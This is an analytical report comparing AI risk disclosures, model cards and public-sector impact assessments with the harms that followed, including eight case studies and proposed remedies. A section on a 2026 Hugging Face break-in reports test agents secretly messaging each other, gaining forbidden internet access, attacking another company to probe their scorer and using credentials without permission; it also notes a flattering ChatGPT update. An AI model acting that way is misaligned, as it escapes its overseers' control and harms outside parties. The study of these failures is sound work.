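*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) does match documents with later outcomes, but it uses companies' financial filings instead of model cards. Companies listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 9,001 AI incidents from three databases. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into the repository's 24 narrower risk types, and the researchers checked whether the types matched.

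Companies had disclosed the right type of risk beforehand in 852 cases, or 45 percent. In another 99 they or a partner disclosed it only afterwards, and in 950 they never did. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet had not warned of harm to the supply of news.

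The researchers also tested whether long lists of risks could explain the matches. They randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year and counted the matches again.

| Kind of incident | Disclosed beforehand | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, including false information and security flaws | 62% | 54% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation, surveillance and concentrated power | 1% | 29% |
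| All matched incidents | 45% | 45% |

Chance cannot explain the near absence of warnings about harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely reason is that such harms rarely cost the company anything, since no single victim can sue. The result for system failures is only 8 points above the shuffled figure, so much of the apparent foresight comes from which companies had the incidents and how many risks they disclosed in general.

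Matching warnings to incidents by type of risk is also a lenient test. In a sample of 94 incidents whose type of risk companies had disclosed both before and after the event, one of the coding models classified 46 of the earlier warnings as specific, 43 as general and 5 as wrong. Tesla, which had written that it expected its vehicles to be involved in fatal accidents, accounted for 26 of the 46 specific warnings. Microsoft had written only that "AI algorithms may be flawed" before its Bing chatbot began making things up. If the sample is typical, companies gave specific warnings of slightly under a quarter of the 1,901 incidents and general warnings of about a fifth.

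Broader categories also make the mismatch look smaller. With the seven categories Rao and colleagues used, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed falls from 50 to 42 percent. For harms to society, it falls from 98 to 58 percent, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to the news media. Rao and colleagues could have missed similar mismatches because their categories were broad.

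Companies disclosed the right type of risk before 28 percent of incidents up to the end of 2022, and before 57 percent from 2023 onwards. They may have become better at anticipating harm, but recall may also have risen simply because they listed many more risks after ChatGPT's release, a problem that also affects the council's list of 200 risks. At the end of 2022 only one company warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, but by the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent of companies did. Only 6 percent of newly listed risks followed a similar incident at the same company within the previous year. The researchers did not measure precision.

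The findings may not apply to model cards, because companies write filings for investors and model cards are for people who may build on a model. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and other companies that do not file with the commission, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

No published study appears to have matched individual model cards with the harms that the same models later caused. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that an existing technical standard already stresses the need to compare predicted and actual outcomes. Such a study would need to link both warnings and incidents to specific models. Rao and colleagues have already linked each warning in their catalogue to a named model. Linking incidents is harder, because a news report may mention only "an AI-generated video" without identifying the model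 or its version.

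## What the assessments missed and why

Large comparisons of model cards and company filings show which kinds of harm these documents miss, but seldom show why. The eight cases are better evidence of the reasons, because courts, auditors and journalists traced how each system worked and what its owners knew. The table lists the main document and the main harm in each case.

| Case | Document and timing | Main harm | Verdict |
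|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Ethical analysis; staff training used it before launch, public eight months after | Higher risk scores for Black families | Foreseen |
| South Wales Police | DPIA, 17 months after the trial began | Too much freedom for officers to choose whom to look for and where | Missed |
| A-level grades | Interim report, released with the results | Private schools gaining most from the small-class exception | Missed |
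| ArriveCAN | AIA, 18 months after launch and eight months before the fault | Quarantine orders that no officer had decided on | Missed |
| Amsterdam | Register entry, around the start of the trial | More wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants | Missed |
| Universal Credit advances and Mobile Fortify | Register entries, about four years and eight months after launch | More wrong flags for older and foreign claimants; people identified wrongly | Missed |
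| Stable Diffusion | Model card, at release | Sexual images of real people made without their consent | Foreseen in general terms |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o system card, about three months after launch | Emotional dependence | Foreseen |

Choosing one harm per case takes some judgement. For example, the reviewers in Allegheny County foresaw higher scores for Black families but missed the household rule that widened the racial gap in scores.

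None of these documents was clearly public before the system went into use. Officials wrote four of them, for the South Wales cameras, ArriveCAN, the advances model and Mobile Fortify, between eight months and four years after launch. All four missed the main harm, even though officials could already see the systems in use. By then each organisation had committed itself to its system and had a reason to describe it favourably.

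### Parts, exceptions and defaults

Assessors tend to describe the part of a system that is new or that their own team runs, but harm often arises from how two parts interact. The Public Health Agency of Canada assessed how ArriveCAN read vaccination documents, but the mistaken orders came from a faulty link between the app and a separate program that border officers used. Ofqual tested the accuracy of its main formula without the exception for small classes.

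Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, found the same difficulty inside a single company. They analysed 107 assessments that employees of a large audio-streaming platform had completed, and interviewed eight people involved. What a listener sees on the platform depends on several systems that feed into one another. Employees reported that they could not always anticipate harms because they did not have a full view of these systems.

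A broader assessment can still be wrong. Amsterdam compared its model with the caseworkers it would replace and tested both for bias, but the city's register entry was wrong about women because the corrected model behaved differently on new applicants.

Assessments also often missed what a system does in unusual cases or when nobody intervenes. Engineers have to decide this to make the software work, so the decisions look like technical details, but they can determine who is harmed by errors. In Allegheny County, one teenager's score could label a whole household high-risk. In ArriveCAN, a field that defaulted to "false" and never changed sent vaccinated people into quarantine.

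Defaults can also do good. Allegheny County investigates families with high scores unless a supervisor objects, and researchers credit this rule with much of the narrowing of the racial gap. Assessors therefore have to work out whom each default affects rather than treat every default as a danger.

### Human checks and later updates

Organisations in most of the government cases relied on a human reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. This protects people only from errors that the reviewer can see and has the power to correct. Canadian border officers reached the right decision about vaccinated travellers, but the app did not act on it. Staff at Britain's welfare department decide whether to pay each flagged request, but by then honest claimants have already waited longer. In Amsterdam an official made every final decision, but the burden on people was the investigation that came before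 it.

Human review worked much better in Allegheny County, where staff had information about the family that the tool did not use and kept the racial gap well below what the tool alone would have produced. An assessment that relies on human review should therefore explain what information the reviewer has that the software does not use, and what happens to people before and after the review.

Assessments also go out of date. Organisations usually assess software at launch, then change it many times, and each change looks too small to justify a new assessment. The Canadian government released 177 versions of ArriveCAN. OpenAI expected the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to have a subtle effect, so it did not announce it.

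More frequent assessments would not have helped in every case, because some assessors missed something in the version they reviewed. The first version of the Allegheny tool already used mental health records, and Amsterdam's register entry described the same model that the city then tried out.

### Misuse and slow harm

Developers write little about deliberate misuse in model cards, even though it accounts for more than a fifth of recorded incidents, perhaps because they know how their model works but have to guess what strangers will do with it. Researchers who design tools for anticipating harm sometimes leave misuse out too. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collected hundreds of cases to help teams spot harmful ideas before development, but excluded deepfake pornography and identity theft. The exclusion was sensible because the paper studied tasks that AI does too badly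 to be safe, and the tools fraudsters use often work very well.

Stable Diffusion's developers listed misuses, so a lack of foresight cannot fully explain the harm that followed. Once they had published the model, they could not stop anyone from using it. Misuse mattered little in the six government cases, where officials mostly used the software as its owners intended. Warnings about misuse are therefore much more relevant to a model card than to a welfare department's assessment.

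Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, build up too slowly for a short test to detect. The teams that Ashar and colleagues studied also found it difficult to measure the long-term effects of a system's decisions about music and podcasts. If a recommendation system slightly favours famous musicians, no single recommendation looks harmful, but lesser-known musicians may lose income over several years.

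A harm that develops slowly is hard to measure, but people may still foresee it. OpenAI described emotional dependence in 2024, before it had a way to test for it. The mistaken quarantine orders took effect within days, yet the agency had not anticipated them.

### Warnings that nobody had to act on

An organization can't enforce a limit on a risk it doesn't measure. OpenAI would have blocked a release that exceeded its limits for hacking or biological threats, but it set no limit for emotional dependence. When no one is responsible for a risk, everyone can assume that someone else is watching it. The reviewers in Allegheny County said the tool was acceptable only with adequate staff and money, and the county made no specific promise in reply.

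At the streaming platform, teams told Ashar and colleagues that they lacked measures of harm, baselines to compare them with, and thresholds for acting. Teams also disagreed or were unsure about where their responsibility ended. A team that used another team's output often had little influence over whether that team fixed a problem. Some had inherited old systems after a reorganisation and did not fully understand them.

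Amsterdam's developers had decided how to measure fairness before the trial, and an elected official had the power to stop the project and did. This did not make the city's forecast more accurate, but the harm from the error ended with the trial.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release. No system card would therefore have covered it, and the people harmed were not its users.

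OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran many copies of each model as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had reduced their safeguards to find out the most they could do. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined an attack.

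Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents therefore looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI first said that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. METR concluded that they had done so mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since most of the agents already had a correct answer but wrongly predicted that the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. They attacked another company without improving their scores. However, METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

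There had been several warnings:

- In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model had gone outside its test environment during a hacking exercise. A part of the exercise had failed to start, and the model found a way to start it, according to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025).
- In June 2026 METR (2026) noted more frequent attempts by OpenAI's newest model to deceive people or get around restrictions. It also warned that traditional tests before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring.
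- On 9 July, two days before the attack began, OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It wrote that the GPT-5.6 models went beyond what users wanted more often than their predecessor, and gave an example in which one used login credentials without permission.

A reader of these warnings would have expected an agent to break rules, but would hardly have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate against another company. OpenAI also wrote in the July card that the new models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. That may have been correct, because the unreleased model led the break-in, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The unreleased model's part in the harm was outside the card's scope, but the card counts as a general prediction of GPT-5.6 Sol's part.

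The timing of system cards explains much of this gap. OpenAI writes them for people who will use a finished product with its safeguards switched on. It later found that ChatGPT's normal settings could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in this test. A reassuring result for the product was therefore a poor guide to how the same model would behave under test conditions.

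Staff had also seen signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

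OpenAI has since given its staff a clearer rule for the most severe alerts, which is to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident.

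### Four explanations

*Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) argues that people who build AI consider too narrow a range of harms. Researchers had concentrated on the unfair distribution of opportunities and demeaning portrayals of groups. In the paper's view, this drew attention away from harms that depend on circumstances and from people who never use the system.

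Several omissions fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion's developers considered people who might see a sexual image, but the line they wrote about sexual content did not mention the person depicted. X treated children mainly as users of its platform, not as people whose photos others might upload. The reviewers in Allegheny County wrote at length about race and did not mention disability.

A failure to imagine the harms cannot be the whole explanation, because in many cases someone already knew of the risk. Ofqual's chair said Ofqual had known that private schools would benefit from the small-class exception. Britain's welfare department published figures on older and foreign claimants, then left them out of the register entry five months later. The Canadian border agency had a help form for travellers who received quarantine notices by mistake two months before the faulty update. OpenAI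 had discussed the risk of flattery before it released the flattering version of ChatGPT.

Andrew Selbst, a law professor, offers a better explanation for these cases in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He argues that regulators have to rely on firms to assess their own systems, because only the firms have the necessary knowledge. This leaves firms with discretion, which they will tend to use to protect profits and avoid legal liability. An honest assessment can delay a product or become evidence in a lawsuit.

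Selbst argues from theories of organisations and regulation and does not measure how often this happens. He limits his argument to private firms, but public bodies have similar reasons to be discreet. A police force or government department may fear a court case or a hostile headline. Canada's questionnaire also gives a system a lower risk score if officials don't know an answer.

Interviews with 25 researchers at technology companies provide some direct evidence about incentives (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025, *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*). The study found that a culture of speed and innovation and the researchers' relationship with product teams affected whether they considered the effects of their work. Researchers also held misconceptions about societal impact and lacked support for assessing it.

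Ashar and colleagues put more weight on practical limits. The employees they studied often wanted to prevent harm but had too little time, data and engineering help. South Wales Police also faced a practical limit, since it could not inspect the manufacturer's secret training data, though it could have commissioned a test. Stable Diffusion's developers could not easily obtain the lists needed to detect known images of child abuse. But incentives partly explain a shortage of time, since managers decide what their staff have time for. Ashar and colleagues studied what employees at one company wrote and said, and did not check which of the predicted harms occurred.

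A more pessimistic view is that some harms cannot be foreseen. The reversal of bias in Amsterdam is the best example. Experts would have struggled to predict its direction, because it depended on how the correction affected people outside the training data. The fault in ArriveCAN's saved forms was equally hard to predict from a description of the app.

But an organisation can prepare for a harm without predicting its exact cause. Amsterdam limited its trial, and the Canadian agencies could have compared two records before sending each order. Most of the harms that nobody predicted in detail could probably have been prevented.

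Of the four explanations, incentives and practical limits account for more of these cases than a lack of imagination. This conclusion is tentative, because investigators look for people who knew about a harm that occurred and rarely for staff who were just as worried about harms that never happened.

### Asking the people affected

One remedy is to ask people outside the organisation. San José, California, put cameras on a municipal vehicle and tested software that recognised objects in the street, including potholes and illegally dumped rubbish but also tents and vehicles in which people were living. The city's privacy office worked with researchers from the institute Data & Society to consult residents about the pilot. Young and Kneese (2025) describe the result in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*.

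Many residents feared that the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They asked what the software was for and whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. During the consultation, *The Guardian* published a front-page article that raised many of the same concerns. The city then dropped its plans to detect tents and occupied vehicles and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the consultation.

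The residents identified the risk, but Young and Kneese think the press made the city act. It is unclear from their account what would have happened without the article, because the city had intended to consider residents' comments before using the software more widely. City staff told Young and Kneese that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. Young and Kneese recommend holding some sessions in public and reporting directly to senior officials, while keeping private sessions for those most at risk.

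Amsterdam also consulted the people affected, who told the city to stop, but it continued. Consultation can improve a forecast, but someone still has to decide how to act on that forecast.

Outside pressure often comes only once a system is in use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, mostly after deploying them. In Arkansas, a new algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and the state abandoned it three years later, after a court ruled against it. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, so they could easily have missed systems that an assessment had quietly stopped.

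### Tools that suggest possible harms

Researchers have built several tools to help developers think of more risks:

- Farsight shows developers news reports about past incidents related to the application they are building, along with possible harms suggested by a language model. In a study with 42 people, participants became better at identifying harms by themselves after using it.
- AHA! combines ways in which an AI system might misbehave with the people it might affect, then asks crowd workers and a language model to describe the resulting harm. It produced 4,113 harms for five imagined systems. Nine professionals who work on responsible AI said in interviews that it suggested some they would not have thought of.
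- RiskRAG drafts the risk section of a model card from existing cards and reported incidents. Developers preferred its drafts to ordinary model cards.

Saxena and colleagues want teams to intervene earlier, when they are choosing what to build. They studied 774 AI applications, including 261 harmful ones, and devised seven charts that compare how well a system must perform with how well it realistically can. For example, voicemail transcription can be useful even with some mistakes, while a court transcript has to be almost perfect. As a first check, they applied the charts to six cases. Using the charts would have prompted useful questions about Allegheny County's tool, but not about Stable Diffusion, which harmed people by producing convincing images.

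Deng and colleagues took the simpler approach of improving the form. Better guidance was needed, because the impact statements that the AI conference NeurIPS began requiring in 2020 were uneven in quality, according to research they cite. They designed a template with the 25 researchers they had interviewed and 16 other experts, then tried it for a week with 15 interns at a large technology company. The trial revealed both strengths and limitations in the template.

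These studies measured how many harms people could name, or how useful they found a tool. None of the results given here shows that the harms people named were the ones that later occurred. AHA! produced more than 800 possible harms per system, which is too many to act on. The tools help most when people fail to imagine possible harms, which was not the main problem at Ofqual or Britain's welfare department.

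### Learning from users' reports

Organisations can also collect reports of problems after release. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a system in which anyone affected by an AI product can report a problem, someone analyses the reports as a group, and certain patterns trigger action. They point to an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, which OpenAI withdrew within days, after many users had complained online.

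Dai and colleagues contrast two American reporting systems. Health officials monitor a database of suspected vaccine side effects for problems that appear more often than expected. Analysis of those reports helped establish that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men. The government's consumer finance bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer it. Dai and colleagues knew of no new law or enforcement action that had resulted from analysing the complaints as a whole.

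Counting complaints can reveal a problem that staff might overlook. Suppose a border agency normally receives five complaints a week about mistaken quarantine orders, then receives 15 in the week after an update. Staff answering the phones might not be alarmed by about two calls a day instead of one. But if complaints arrived independently at the old rate, a week with 15 or more would occur by chance less than once in 4,000 weeks. An automatic count could have alerted the agency before most travellers had finished their quarantine.

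Dai and colleagues make a proposal but do not test it, and they found no mainstream AI product with a reporting system that met their definition. Relying on social media instead favours harms that make engaging posts. A funny screenshot could easily show a chatbot's flattery, but accounts of people sinking into delusions over several weeks led to no comparable response from OpenAI.

Reporting also requires people to know that software affected them. ChatGPT users know this, but a family in Allegheny County cannot report a score it has never seen. Public bodies would first have to tell people about such systems. Even then, people report harm only after it has happened, so reports can limit the damage but not prevent all of it.

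### Longer lists or better forecasts

A longer list can cover more harms without making any prediction more accurate. A better forecast includes a claim that could later prove wrong, such as how often a problem will occur.

OpenAI has begun to make forecasts of this kind with a method it calls deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes that model's last answer, and lets the new model answer instead. It uses the share of unwanted answers as its forecast. After release, it can take the same measurement on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that this generally worked better than traditional tests, partly because models have fewer clues that someone is testing them. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92 percent of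 the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used a simulation to forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of answers, and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. It also checked the simulation on the previous model, GPT-5.5, which was already in use. In half of the categories, the simulated rate was within a factor of 1.2 of the real one, so if the simulation predicted 100 bad answers, the real number would be between about 83 and 120.

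However, OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its measurement method. People can learn little from forecasts if the method changes before anyone compares the forecasts with the results.

The company also simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol for programming. The simulation predicted an increase in serious unauthorised actions compared with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. The simulation forecast this worrying tendency well, but it covered ordinary work by staff, not hundreds of agents given impossible tasks.

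The method starts from old conversations, so it will miss uses that nobody has tried yet. It also evaluates the next answer, which reveals little about a user who becomes dependent over six months. Few outsiders can repeat it with the same data, because the conversations are private.

Public bodies could make testable forecasts without such technology. Amsterdam's officials could have written that the model would wrongly flag women at most 10 percent more often than men, and named the person who would stop the trial if the gap exceeded that limit. The actual gap of 22 percent would have contradicted that forecast. The officials would also have needed to decide in advance how many applications to test, because a gap of that size can arise by chance when the number of wrong flags is small.
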